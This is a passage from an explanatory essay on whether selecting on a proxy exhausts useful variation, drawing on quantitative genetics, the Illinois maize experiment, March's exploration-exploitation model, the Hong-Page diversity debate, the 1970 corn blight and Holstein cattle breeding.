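The covariance measures how strongly fitter individuals tend to have more of the trait. Δz is the average difference in the trait between a parent's offspring and the parent, for example because of mutation, and E* averages this over all parents, weighted by their number of offspring. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation in a few lines and then lets z be fitness. The covariance then becomes a variance, and if there is no mutation, the equation gives the rule in the example above, that mean fitness rises by Var(f)/f̄ per generation.

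The equation also covers traits that nobody is selecting for. Hill, a livestock geneticist, reports in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (2010) that intensive selection for production reduced fertility in dairy cattle and weakened the legs of meat chickens. The fastest-growing chickens tended to have weaker legs, so the covariance between growth and leg strength was negative and average leg strength fell.

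In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher stated his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Evolution is guaranteed to raise mean fitness only under restrictive conditions, though many readers took the theorem to mean that it always does. Baez explains that when the fitness of each type depends on what the other types are doing, the mean changes for two reasons. The types' shares of the population change, which adds an amount always equal to the variance, and their fitnesses also change, which can raise or lower the mean. In a crowded wood, for example, taller trees get more light and leave more seeds, so height spreads. Once every tree is tall, each gets about as much light as before but has a longer trunk to support.

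Price proposed in 1972 that Fisher meant only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from changing gene frequencies, with the average effect of each gene held constant. On this reading, the theorem is correct but much weaker. The mathematician Warren Ewens concluded that it "does not provide the substantial biological statement that Fisher claimed". Baez uses the same equations to derive a more general result, that variance in fitness determines how fast the make-up of the population changes, even when it does not bring progress.

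Fisher's theorem describes a single moment, so it does not imply that variation runs out. To conclude that the variance shrinks to zero, we must also assume that each type's fitness stays fixed and that no new types arrive.

### Selecting on an imperfect measure

Breeders select on a measurement such as an animal's weight, which is a proxy for the genes it will pass on. Their basic formula is the *breeder's equation*,

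R = h²S

S is the difference between the average of the selected parents and that of the whole population, and R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. h² is the *heritability*, the fraction of the trait's variance that comes from gene effects parents pass on reliably. Suppose a flock averages 2 kg, the breeder keeps birds that average 2.4 kg, and the heritability of weight is 25 per cent. Then S is 0.4 kg and R is 0.1 kg, so the chicks will average 2.1 kg when they reach the same age. If the birds differed in weight only because of how much they had eaten, h² would be zero and selection would not make the next generation heavier.

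The equation predicts one generation. An example shows how much variation selection leaves for the next. Suppose a proxy and a goal both follow bell curves with a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.7, and selection keeps the top tenth on the proxy. The goal then consists of 0.7 times the proxy plus a remainder unrelated to it, so before selection 0.7² = 0.49 of the goal's variance comes from the proxy and 0.51 from the remainder.

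The cut-off lies x = 1.282 standard deviations above the mean, and those who clear it average i = 1.755. *Response to genomic selection* gives the formula for the proportion of the proxy's variance that such a cut removes:

k = i(i − x) = 1.755 × (1.755 − 1.282) ≈ 0.83

So the proxy keeps only about 17 per cent of its variance. The part of the goal that comes from the proxy shrinks in the same proportion, from 0.49 to 0.08, while the remainder stays at 0.51. The goal therefore keeps about 59 per cent of its variance. Among those selected, the correlation between proxy and goal is

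0.7 × √(0.169/0.593) ≈ 0.37

The average goal has risen by 0.7 × 1.755 ≈ 1.23 standard deviations. If the regulator now keeps the top tenth of the survivors, the average rises by only another 0.64, about half as much, because the survivors differ less on the part of the goal that the proxy measures. A worse proxy, with a correlation of 0.3, would have left the goal with 93 per cent of its variance but raised the average by only 0.53.

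If the survivors are animals and the goal is their genetic merit, their offspring will vary more than they do, because each offspring gets a random half of each parent's genes. In the standard model, half of the genetic variance is between families and half is within them. Selecting the parents reduces the between-family half to 59 per cent of its original size and doesn't change the within-family half, so the offspring have about 80 per cent of the original variance.

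This drop is the *Bulmer effect*, which Michael Bulmer described in 1971. It arises even when no gene variant has disappeared, because selection makes variants with opposite effects occur together more often, so their effects partly cancel out. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* explains it with two genes. Each has a plus version, which adds 1 to a trait, and a minus version, which adds nothing. The four combinations start out equally common, so the trait has a variance of 0.5. Suppose individuals with two minuses leave 50% fewer offspring than average, and those with two pluses leave 50% more. The plus versions become more common, which by itself would reduce the variance to 0.47. The variance actually falls to 0.44, because a plus at one gene now occurs with a minus at the other more often than it would by chance.

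*Recombination*, the reshuffling of genes when the body makes eggs and sperm, gradually breaks up these pairings, so this part of the loss persists under steady selection but reverses if selection stops. In the records of 530,572 Manech Tête Rousse dairy ewes, this loss was about 13 per cent of the genetic variance.

The longer-term loss is harder to reverse. Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2022), in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, simulated a livestock population for 50 generations, with new mutations arising throughout. The genetic variance stayed about constant when parents were chosen at random. When the best fifth of each sex became parents, it fell by more than 20 per cent in the first three generations, mostly through the Bulmer effect, and kept falling as gene variants disappeared. Selection on each animal's own performance left about 40 per cent of the variance after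 50 generations. Adding information from relatives left about 25 per cent, and selection on DNA markers left from under 20 to 24 per cent.

The most accurate method, which combined markers with the animal's own performance, produced the fastest gains at the start. By generation 50, selection on own performance alone had overtaken the method based on relatives. In the version of the simulation where the effect of one gene depended on others, it had also overtaken the marker-based methods. More accurate selection used up the variation sooner, leaving less for later generations.

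### Traits that nobody measures

In the example with the proxy and the goal, the part of the goal that the proxy did not measure kept all its variance. That holds for a large population, but selection usually leaves few parents, and they cannot carry all the variation that a large population had.

Suppose the dealer has 40 sellers, keeps the best four and hires copies of them. If only one of the 40 speaks Portuguese, and that has nothing to do with selling cars, there is a 90 per cent chance that the dealership loses its Portuguese speaker, even though nobody selected against the language.

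Geneticists call such chance changes in the frequency of variants *drift*. In a population with the equivalent of N equally successful parents, drift removes on average 1/(2N) of the remaining variation each generation. With 50 parents, that is 1 per cent per generation and about 40 per cent over 50 generations. Drift affects every gene, including those unrelated to the trait under selection. Selection speeds it up because relatives tend to have similar scores, so a breeder who keeps the top scorers often keeps several from the same few families. The resulting inbreeding is well known in dairy cattle.

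*Reliability of pedigree-based and genomic evaluations in selected populations* separates these losses in a simulation. It measures *genic variance*, which excludes the temporary pairings behind the Bulmer effect. Over 20 generations, this variance fell from 0.28 to 0.25 with random parents and to 0.22 with selected ones. Three-quarters of the loss under selection (0.045 of 0.06) came from inbreeding, which also reduces variation in unmeasured traits. The other 0.015 came from selection acting directly on the genes for the trait.

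Variants can also disappear because of where they sit on a chromosome. Offspring usually inherit neighbouring genes together. When a useful mutation arises on a single chromosome and spreads quickly to the whole population, the variants next to it spread too, which is called *genetic hitchhiking*, and the alternatives to those variants vanish. Recombination can separate the mutation from its neighbours, but a faster spread leaves less time for this, so a longer stretch of chromosome loses its variation.

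In real populations, it is often hard to tell whether selection or genetic drift caused a genetic change. Lines of meat chickens bred for different weights came to differ at more than 100 regions of the genome, but *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* points out that separating the effects of the two processes is not simple.

### What replenishes variation

Everything so far has concerned loss. Against it stand mutation, recombination and some forms of selection that keep alternatives in the population.

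According to Hill, mutation adds about 0.1 per cent to the heritability of a typical trait in each generation, a figure that is similar across many traits and species. That can be enough to keep a trait responding to selection. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* describes selection on flowering time in maize that was already highly inbred. Within a few generations, the plants flowered at strikingly different times from the original seed lot. One existing variant with a large effect caused some of this change, and new mutations probably caused the rest. In another experiment, researchers selected flour beetles for pupal weight for 130 generations. The weight kept increasing and the genetic variance fell only slightly, which *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* attributes mainly to new mutations.

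Selection itself can preserve a variant. Ahmed and colleagues describe a gene for which individuals with two ordinary copies have a fitness of 1, those with one ordinary and one harmful copy 1.2, and those with two harmful copies 0.01. Two harmful copies are nearly lethal, but the harmful version still settles at about 14 per cent of all copies, because when it is rare almost every carrier has only one and so has the highest fitness. Sickle-cell anaemia persists in malarial regions for this reason.

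Variants can also survive because each does well when another is common, as in rock, paper, scissors. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) describes populations that can follow a repeating cycle without losing any type. Mean fitness rises and falls during the cycle, but its average over a full cycle does not change. A single fixed scale of merit, like the dealer's monthly count, does not protect variants in this way, because being rare does not raise a low scorer's score.

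### The Illinois maize experiment

The strongest evidence that selection need not exhaust variation comes from a maize experiment that C. G. Hopkins began at the University of Illinois in 1896. Starting from a single variety, Burr's White, he selected for the amount of oil and protein in the kernel. He and his successors bred separate strains for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein, analysing individual ears in each generation and keeping about one in five. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the results up to 2005, when the high-oil strain had been through 106 generations.

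Oil in that strain rose from about 4.7 per cent of the kernel to about 22 per cent at generation 100, far beyond anything known in unselected maize. The gain per generation slowed only from 2.2 to 1.6 grams of oil per kilogram. The low-oil and low-protein strains did stop responding to selection, but the low-oil kernels had hardly any oil left to lose, and Hill presumes the low-protein strain had reached the minimum protein a seed needs to survive.

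After 48 generations the breeders reversed the direction of selection in part of each strain to find out whether the variation had gone. Oil fell in the reversed high-oil strain and rose again when they switched that strain back seven generations later. The reversed low-oil strain also responded, but it was slower to do so. Estimates of the genetic variance in the high strains at generations 69 and 98 did not differ significantly.

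Dudley considers several explanations. The original variety probably carried many variants for high oil, most of them uncommon. By one estimate, at least 69 genes were involved, and the favourable variants had an average frequency of about 0.22. When selection makes an uncommon variant more common, the variance it contributes increases at first, as it did for type C when it started at 1 per cent. This can offset the loss from variants that have already taken over. A gene's effect may also depend on which other genes are present, so changes in those genes can make a previously unimportant one matter. New mutations probably contributed too. In the high-protein strain, nitrogen fertiliser helped from generation 53 onwards, presumably because plants with variants for more protein could then express them.

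A rough calculation suggests that the simplest model, in which a trait depends on countless genes with tiny effects, does not fully explain the rise in oil. According to Hill, the variation present at the start can supply a total response under this model of 2N times the early response per generation, where N is the effective number of parents. Dudley reports that inbreeding in every strain had passed 0.8 by generation 70, which implies no more than about 22 effective parents. With an early response of 2.2 grams of oil per kilogram per generation, the limit would be about 44 × 2.2, or 97 grams per kilogram. The actual rise was about 177 grams.

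A century of strict selection did not use up the variation in oil, but the experiment gives much more cause for concern about the rest of the plant. An inbreeding coefficient of 0.8 means that chance alone should have removed about 80 per cent of the variation within the strain at a typical gene unrelated to oil. *Genes and genetics belong to maize haploid induction* reports that drift could largely explain the differences between the high-oil and low-oil strains at six enzyme genes after 68 rounds of selection. Starch also fell from 43.5 to 33.6 per cent of the kernel between generations 65 and 100 of the high-oil strain, although nobody was selecting against it.

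### Loss against renewal

Whether selection uses up variation depends on whether the population loses it faster than new variation arrives. For a trait whose genes have no effect on survival or reproduction, Hill gives the balance between drift and mutation as

V = 2NVₘ

where V is the genetic variance that the population settles at, Vₘ is the variance that mutation adds in each generation, and N is again the effective number of parents. At the typical mutation rate, 250 parents would maintain a heritability of about one-third. With 25 parents, the same formula gives about 5 per cent. Real populations do not follow it closely, because many mutations are harmful and natural selection removes them, and selection on the trait itself lowers the balance further.

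The same comparison decides what happens to types A, B and C. In *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), Farzulla gives a formula for the shares at which competing types settle when a fixed fraction of offspring take a type at random. If the fraction is 1 per cent, A persists at about 2 per cent of the population, or 20 individuals in 1,000, which can multiply if conditions change. If the fraction is one in 10,000, A's expected number is 0.2, so most of the time there will be none. People who design learning systems have to supply this random variation themselves. In *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026), Jung, Asnacios and colleagues modelled simple robots that copy the behaviour of more successful neighbours, and included small random changes so that the robots would not all end up behaving alike.

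Mutation also restores variation in a quantity much more easily than it restores a particular lost variant. Dozens of genes can raise the oil content of a maize kernel, so a mutation in any of them can help. But resistance to a new disease may depend on one variant of one gene, and once that variant is lost, mutations elsewhere can't replace it.

Commercial and fancy breeds of chicken have lost about half the gene variants of the wild jungle fowl, mostly early in domestication, yet the heritability of body weight is still around 25 per cent. When breeders began to select for stronger legs, the legs improved, so the variation they needed was still there. Hill calculates that, of the more than 40 billion chickens raised each year, more than 50 carry a new mutation at any given position in the DNA. But nearly all of them hatch in flocks raised for meat or eggs, and breeders take the next generation's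 parents from small nucleus flocks. A useful mutation in a meat bird is lost unless somebody notices it. Hill thinks noticing it would be impossible if it had only a small effect on weight, but might be possible if it gave resistance to a disease.

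## When lost variation matters and when it does not

Losing a gene for disease resistance does a breeder no harm if the disease never arrives, and little harm if another flock still carries the gene. The argument therefore depends on its third and fourth premises, that some lost variation would have had later value and that it is hard to restore. Neither premise holds for variation in general, because people use the word "diversity" for several things, some of which have no later use.

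Some wheat plants in a valley have red grain and some have white, but they grow equally well and make the same bread. This difference is harmless, and losing it would not hurt the farmers. Other plants carry a defect that lowers their yield in every soil and season. This variation is error, and the farmers are better off without it. A variety that yields slightly less than the main one may resist a fungus that kills the main one. It is a backup, because it does the same job but fails under different conditions. A weedy relative at the edge of a field may be useless as a crop but still be raw material for solutions nobody has found yet, because it may carry a gene that a breeder could one day cross into wheat.

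Lost variation matters only if it included backups or raw material, and a count of varieties does not distinguish these from the rest. A valley could have forty grain colours and still lose its whole harvest to one fungus. Farmers cannot always tell in advance which plants will be useful, because a plant that has done badly in every season so far may do well in conditions that have not yet occurred.

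### What a reserve is worth

*Option value* is what it is worth to keep an alternative available in case you need it later. Suppose a farm yields 10 a year if the farmer sows variety A everywhere, and 8 with variety B. Keeping 5 per cent of the land in B costs 0.05 × (10 − 8) = 0.1 a year. Now suppose that a disease could end A for good, and that without B's seed the farmer would harvest nothing for ten years while breeders developed a replacement. With the seed, the farmer can switch to B and harvest 8 a year, which saves 80 in total. If p is the chance that A fails in any given year, the reserve pays when

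80p > 0.1

which means p > 0.00125, or 0.125 per cent a year. That is one failure in 800 years.

If someone could recreate B in one year, the reserve would save only one harvest of 8. It would be worth keeping only if p were above 1.25 per cent, or one failure in 80 years. So the time needed to restore a lost variety matters as much as the chance of needing it.

The calculation also assumes that B survives whatever kills A. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the same disease kills both, the expected saving falls to 16 and the threshold rises to 0.625 per cent. The farmer may also not know which variety to keep. If there are ten minor varieties that each yield 8, and only one would survive the disease, growing each of them on 5 per cent of the land reduces the harvest by 1 a year. The threshold is then 1.25 per cent, even if a replacement takes ten years.

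Few farms have records that could distinguish a risk of 1 in 800 from one of 1 in 8,000. A manager who scraps the reserve can report a saving every year. If scrapping it was a mistake, the manager will probably have retired before anyone can show this.

### Why search loses out

The organisation theorist James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, explained how organisations come to neglect *exploration* (the search for alternatives) in favour of *exploitation* (using and refining what already works) without anyone deciding to. Improving an existing product usually brings a fairly certain return soon, and the people who did the work receive it. Basic research may take decades to bring a return, benefit somebody else, or produce nothing. An organisation that learns from its results therefore gets quicker and clearer encouragement to exploit. Practice also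 makes it better at what it already does, which raises the reward for continuing. It can become so good at an inferior method that a superior one looks worse at first.

March's model shows what this kind of learning does to variation. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. An organisation has 50 members, and on each fact a member believes 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). These beliefs are random at the start. The organisation also has an official set of beliefs, the *code*, which starts with no opinions. Nobody observes reality directly. In each period, members who disagree with an opinion in the code adopt it with probability p₁. The code, in turn, learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If k more of them disagree with the code on some fact than agree with it, the code switches to the majority view with probability

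1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ

For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, it switches 87.5 per cent of the time.

Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, even if some of the shared beliefs are false. Across March's 80 runs of the model for each setting, the organisation's final beliefs were most accurate when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly from the code. Members who learn fast benefit at first, because the code is more accurate than the average member. But the code can only learn from people who disagree with it, and fast learners soon stop disagreeing. In a mixed organisation, slow learners contributed most of the improvement but fast learners got most of the benefit, so individuals had no incentive to learn slowly.

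March then made the world change by giving each fact a 2 per cent chance of flipping in each period. The code improved for a while, but once the members had converged on it, it could no longer follow the changes, and its accuracy fell to chance. When newcomers with random beliefs replaced about a tenth of the members each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. On average, the newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, and they held false beliefs as often as true ones, but they helped because they were occasionally right where the code was wrong. Even beliefs that are often false can therefore be useful, provided that something separates the good ideas from the bad.

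Variation is easy to restore in this model, because the organisation can always hire people who think differently. March noted that turnover would help much less if the recruits already shared the organisation's beliefs. In a profession where everyone trains in the same few places, that may be the only kind of recruit available. (Philosophers have built related models of research communities.)

A recent model derived from March's casts doubt on the idea that variation works mainly as insurance. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated 100 firms over 400 rounds. Each firm makes 48 yes-or-no decisions, and the payoff from one can depend on others. A firm changes one decision at a time and learns from other firms only when it gets stuck. The payoffs change after 200 rounds. When the firms were nearly alike, this change on average improved the best result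 that any firm eventually reached, because firms that had run out of improvements could find new ones. When the firms were diverse, the change worsened the best result, because it devalued a useful stock of shared practices.

The diverse industries still finished ahead in every condition. A complete change of payoffs removed about half of their advantage, but even then they did better than uniform industries whose payoffs had not changed. Their variation had been valuable as raw material well before the change, but it did not protect them from it.

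The loss of diversity also depended on how firms learned from each other. Over the second half of the run, diversity fell by 0.140 on the model's scale when firms copied the best visible firm, and by 0.060 when they chose from a list of practices common among the leaders and checked how well each would suit them.

### Can a diverse group beat the ablest people?

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) describes a simulation in which variation is useful even though the problem never changes. Solvers search for a high value among 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three moves, such as 1, 4 and 11 steps clockwise, and tries them in turn, moving whenever the new point has a higher value. In a group, one solver searches until stuck, the next starts from there, and they continue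 until nobody can improve the result.

With moves of up to 12 steps, groups of the ten best solvers scored 92.6 on average, and groups of ten solvers picked at random scored 94.5. With moves of up to 20 steps, the scores were 93.5 and 96.1. The best solvers shared many moves, so they tended to get stuck at the same points.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem with four assumptions: no solver ever makes a solution worse, no solver always finds the best one, for any solution short of the best at least one solver can improve on it, and one solver has the highest average score. Under these assumptions, there are group sizes for which a random group beats a group of the best individuals from a larger random pool. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example that meets the assumptions, with three solvers and four solutions, a to d. The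 table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Start (value) | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.50) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1.00) | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best, with an average of 0.75 over the four starts, while the others average about 0.69. Ten copies of solver 1 do no better than one, because they all get stuck at b. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. Even the two weaker solvers, 2 and 3, together average 0.81, which is better than any number of copies of solver 1. But adding solver 3 to solver 1 gains nothing, even though the two differ, because solver 3 cannot move from b either.

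In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both the theorem and the simulation. The theorem is false as stated because it fails if two solutions can have the same value. Thompson argued that the corrected version is trivial. If there are six solvers, one for each face of a die, fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. The best fifty from 10,000 rolls will be fifty copies of the same solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. An employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant, so the theorem has no bearing on hiring. Thompson thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, since groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random group.

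*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of these criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but values the point about randomness. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but consider the result weak. It guarantees that suitable group sizes exist, which is not enough to infer how to choose a real team of ten.

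The objection about randomness has a better answer. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends diversity as the explanation, and Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) tested that explanation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They replicated the original result, with random groups beating groups of the best individual solvers in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares moves position by position, so it counts a solver with moves 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with moves 9, 5 and 6. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different moves as possible, and these groups beat the random ones.

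The result is also less impressive because, as Reijula and Kuorikoski found, nearly half of the random groups of ten had all twelve possible moves between them. Such a group can try every move, which few real teams can do.

The original simulation also gave ability little chance to matter. The values around each ring were random, so a solver who did well on one ring was no more likely than anyone else to do well on another. Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values, and skill began to carry over. Beyond a certain smoothness, groups of the best individuals narrowly beat random groups (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). When solvers could choose from a wider range of moves, the random groups won again. Romaniega proved that ability beats diversity after changing the theorem's assumptions, for instance by ruling out copies.

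The most useful finding for the third premise is about whether skill carries over. If success on the old problem does not predict success on the new one, a group of past winners will be no more skilled at the new problem than a random group, and it will have fewer different moves. If skill does carry over, the past winners will probably still do well and will seldom need the people they replaced.

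### Bet-hedging

Biologists use the term *bet-hedging* for strategies that accept lower average success in return for lower risk. Many desert plants leave some of their seeds dormant in the soil each year. Suppose good and bad years are equally common. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed always survives. If every seed germinates, the plant's line multiplies by 2 in an average year, but the first bad year wipes it out. If only a third germinate, the line doubles in a good year and shrinks to two-thirds in a bad one. Its average is only 1.33, but over ten good and ten bad years it grows by a factor of

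(2 × 2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 18

Long-run growth depends on multiplying the yearly rates together, so a single zero is fatal however good the other years are.

The ecologist Dan Cohen developed this theory in 1966. Lawrence Venable later tested it on about two decades of records from the Sonoran Desert and found that a smaller share of seeds tended to germinate in species whose success varied more from year to year. Salmon fisheries can benefit similarly from many separate populations that do well in different years.

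A hedging plant produces both kinds of offspring, so its line recovers the mixture after every season. But selection can still remove the hedging type itself. In good years, plants whose seeds all germinate multiply by 4 a year and hedgers by 2. If the two types start out equally common, hedgers are outnumbered 1,024 to 1 after ten good years. A patch with room for 1,000 seeds would then hold about one seed from a hedger, and if chance removed it, the next drought would leave no survivors.

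### A test for claimed cases

Four questions can test any claim that optimising a proxy used up something people later needed:

1. **Was variation lost?** A change in the average is not enough. Someone has to show that particular variants disappeared, or that the spread shrank and did not recover when selection stopped.
2. **Did the proxy cause the loss?** The best evidence is a comparison with a similar population that nobody selected in this way. Chance, a change in the law or a shortage of money can also remove variants.
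3. **Was it needed later?** This requires an actual problem and a reason to think that a lost variant would have helped. If the problem is only possible, the loss is one of option value, and its size depends on how likely the problem is.
4. **Could it be restored?** What matters is how long this would take and what it would cost, including the harm done in the meantime.

Commercial chickens meet only part of this test. They lost many gene variants, but most of the loss happened too early for modern selection for meat and eggs to be the main cause. The flocks also kept enough variation for breeders to select for stronger legs when they later wanted them. Breeders could recover some lost variants by crossing their birds with jungle fowl, which still live wild in Asia, though the breeders would then need many generations of selection to get back to a commercial bird.

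## Crops, herds, forests and fisheries

### The corn blight of 1970

In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop. It could do so much damage because nearly all the plants shared one trait, which seed companies had adopted to make seed more cheaply.

Farmers buy hybrid maize because a cross between two inbred lines yields far more than either line. To make hybrid seed, a company plants the two lines in neighbouring rows and lets one pollinate the other. But a maize plant has male flowers in the tassel at its top and female flowers on its ears, so it can also pollinate itself. To prevent this, companies used to send crews through the fields every summer to pull the tassels off the seed-bearing rows. In the 1950s they began to use *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm*, or cms-T, instead. Plants with this trait make no working pollen, so nobody has to remove their tassels.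 The trait comes from a gene in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which a seed gets only from its mother plant. Every hybrid seed from a cms-T mother therefore carried it too. (Other genes, from the father, restored the pollen so that the farmer's plants could set grain.)

The proxy was the cost of producing high-yielding seed, which did not account for how the plants would cope with a disease that had not yet reached them. By 1970 up to 90 per cent of the country's maize had this cytoplasm, according to the journalist Saima Sidik. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* reports that in the spring of that year the plant pathologist Art Hooker pointed out that breeders used many different inbred lines, but nearly all with the same cytoplasm. The crop was a *monoculture*, a population in which nearly all members are alike in some respect that affects whether they fail, and the variety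 in the rest of the plants' genes gave little protection.

Southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease in the United States until 1969, when a new form of the fungus, race T, appeared in scattered fields. Bauer wrote soon afterwards in *The Corn Blight Problem* that nobody knew where it had come from. Race T makes a toxin that acts on a protein in the plant's mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy. Only cms-T plants have this protein, and the gene for it also makes them male-sterile, as *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* explains. So when companies selected plants for cheap seed production, the proxy in this case, they also selected the vulnerability to race T.

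There had been warnings before the epidemic, and researchers had found the new race in the Philippines as early as 1961 (Bruns, 2017, *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*). A plant pathologist recalls seeing a different disease, yellow leaf blight, in seed fields before the epidemic (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). It had badly blighted the male-sterile plants but hardly affected the pollen parents beside them. The pathologist and a colleague, Deane Arny, then planted pairs of inbreds that differed only in their cytoplasm, and only those with cms-T were susceptible. Don Duvick, the chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, said in Minnesota Public Radio's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known about the susceptibility to southern corn leaf blight.

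The spring of 1970 was unusually warm and wet, and the blight spread from Florida to Minnesota. The average yield fell from 86 bushels an acre to 72. Bruns puts the loss at $1 billion in 1970 dollars.

The recovery was quick because seed companies already owned resistant versions of their lines. A male-sterile line cannot reproduce itself, so a company maintains it by pollinating it with a fertile line that has the same nuclear genes but ordinary cytoplasm. Companies only had to multiply these fertile, resistant lines, partly in winter nurseries in warmer places, and go back to pulling tassels. The replacement hybrids resisted the disease but did not perform as well as the old ones, according to North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*. The average yield was back to 88 bushels in 1971. In 1972 it was 10 per cent higher than in any earlier year, according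 to the plant pathologist Jerald Pataky.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* disputes the textbook story that breeders blundered. It describes the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful technology, and stresses that public researchers helped to end it within a year. The Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) reports a similar objection from a reader, who once showed a seminar audience a graph of about 70 years of American maize yields without the dates. Nobody could pick out the blight year when asked. The droughts of 1983 and 1988 each cut the average yield by nearly 30 per cent, about twice as much as the blight.

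These objections are right about the size of the damage but less convincing as a defence of the breeders' foresight, since the Philippine discovery was nine years old by then. The case meets the first three parts of the test: resistant plants had almost vanished from the fields, the drive for cheaper seed had caused this, and farmers needed them. But bringing them back took only a season or two, because the companies had kept the fertile twins. Otherwise they would have had to breed resistant lines again, and the losses could have continued for years.

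### Has breeding narrowed crops in general?

Farmers plant uniform crops because they yield more, and most of these crops never suffer losses like those of 1970. American maize yielded about 25 bushels an acre in the 1930s, when farmers were just starting to plant hybrids, and yields about 180 now. Breeding accounts for roughly half of the increase, and fertiliser, machinery and denser planting for most of the rest. Anyone assessing the harm from uniformity has to weigh it against gains of this size.

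It is also less clear than people assume that modern breeding has made crops more alike. In 2010 van de Wouw and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 44 papers that had compared varieties from different decades of the twentieth century by their DNA or proteins. The papers covered eight field crops, more than half of them dealing with wheat. For each variety set, the diversity index was

H = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

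where pᵢ is the share of varieties that carry version i of a gene. H is the chance that two varieties picked at random have different versions. If a gene has two versions and half of the varieties carry each, H is 0.5.

The index fell by about 6 per cent between the 1950s and the 1960s, when short-strawed cereals were spreading, and then recovered. It showed no downward trend over the century. One likely reason is that breeders brought in material from seed banks and wild relatives.

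Results for single crops vary widely. *Breeding Has Increased the Diversity of Cultivated Tomato in The Netherlands* found a nine-fold increase in diversity since the 1960s. *Genome-wide reduction of genetic diversity in wheat breeding* found that the 20 most recent wheat varieties in Canada had a net 17 per cent less variation than the 20 earliest. *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* describes pressures both for and against diversity. Uniform plants are cheaper to harvest and sell, but breeders need new genes for pest resistance, and buyers' tastes differ. The FAO, the United Nations food agency, could not identify a general trend in diversity in farmers' fields since 1996 from its member countries' reports.

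The meta-analysis is good evidence against a steady narrowing, but it doesn't cover three kinds of loss:

- It starts with modern varieties, so it leaves out the earlier step in which they replaced farmers' traditional ones. Several studies found a loss at that step, which may have been the largest.
- It counts the varieties that breeders released, not the area farmers planted with each. If most farmers choose the same variety, the fields are uniform however long the catalogue is.
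- H barely responds to rare versions of a gene. If one variety in a hundred carries a version, H for that gene is about 0.02, so losing it altogether changes the average very little. In the Canadian wheat, most of the versions that disappeared had been present in only a few of the early varieties.

The last of these matters most for the third premise, because the gene that a breeder needs against a new disease may well be rare. The index could also have missed the danger in 1970, because the inbred lines differed in their nuclear genes, where most of the markers in such studies lie, but were alike in their cytoplasm.

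### Holstein cattle

Holsteins, the black-and-white cows that produce most American milk, have been selected much more strictly than any field crop. Farmers began using artificial insemination in the 1940s, and frozen semen later allowed bulls to father calves long after their deaths. Breeders ranked the bulls mainly by how much milk their daughters gave. According to Undark's *From Two Bulls, 9 Million Dairy Cows*, an American dairy cow gave about 5,300 pounds of milk a year in 1950, and the average Holstein now gives more than 23,000. Breeding made the biggest difference, though better feeding and management also helped.

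The most quoted figure on the loss of variation is the number of male lines. *A limited number of Y chromosome lineages* (2015) traced the male ancestry of 62,897 North American bulls born between 1950 and 2013. Of the bulls born in the 2010s, 51.06 per cent descended in the male line from Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation, 48.78 per cent from Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief and 0.16 per cent from Penstate Ivanhoe Star. All three lines go back to two bulls born in 1880.

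The loss of male lines is less serious than it sounds. A bull's male line ends when none of his sons breeds, even if thousands of his daughters do and pass on his genes other than those on the Y chromosome. *Three “young” bulls*, in Hoard's Dairyman, makes this point and argues that the shortage of male lines is probably not a real problem for breeders. Selection for milk yield was also not the only cause of the losses. Star and his son Bell carried two lethal genetic defects, and semen companies discarded many of their male descendants for that reason.

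The effective number of parents is a better guide to the loss of genetic variation than the number of animals. There are millions of North American Holsteins, but *Effect of recent and ancient inbreeding on production and fertility traits* cites an estimate of 43 to 66 for their effective number of parents. At that size, genetic drift removes about 1 per cent of the remaining variation per generation.

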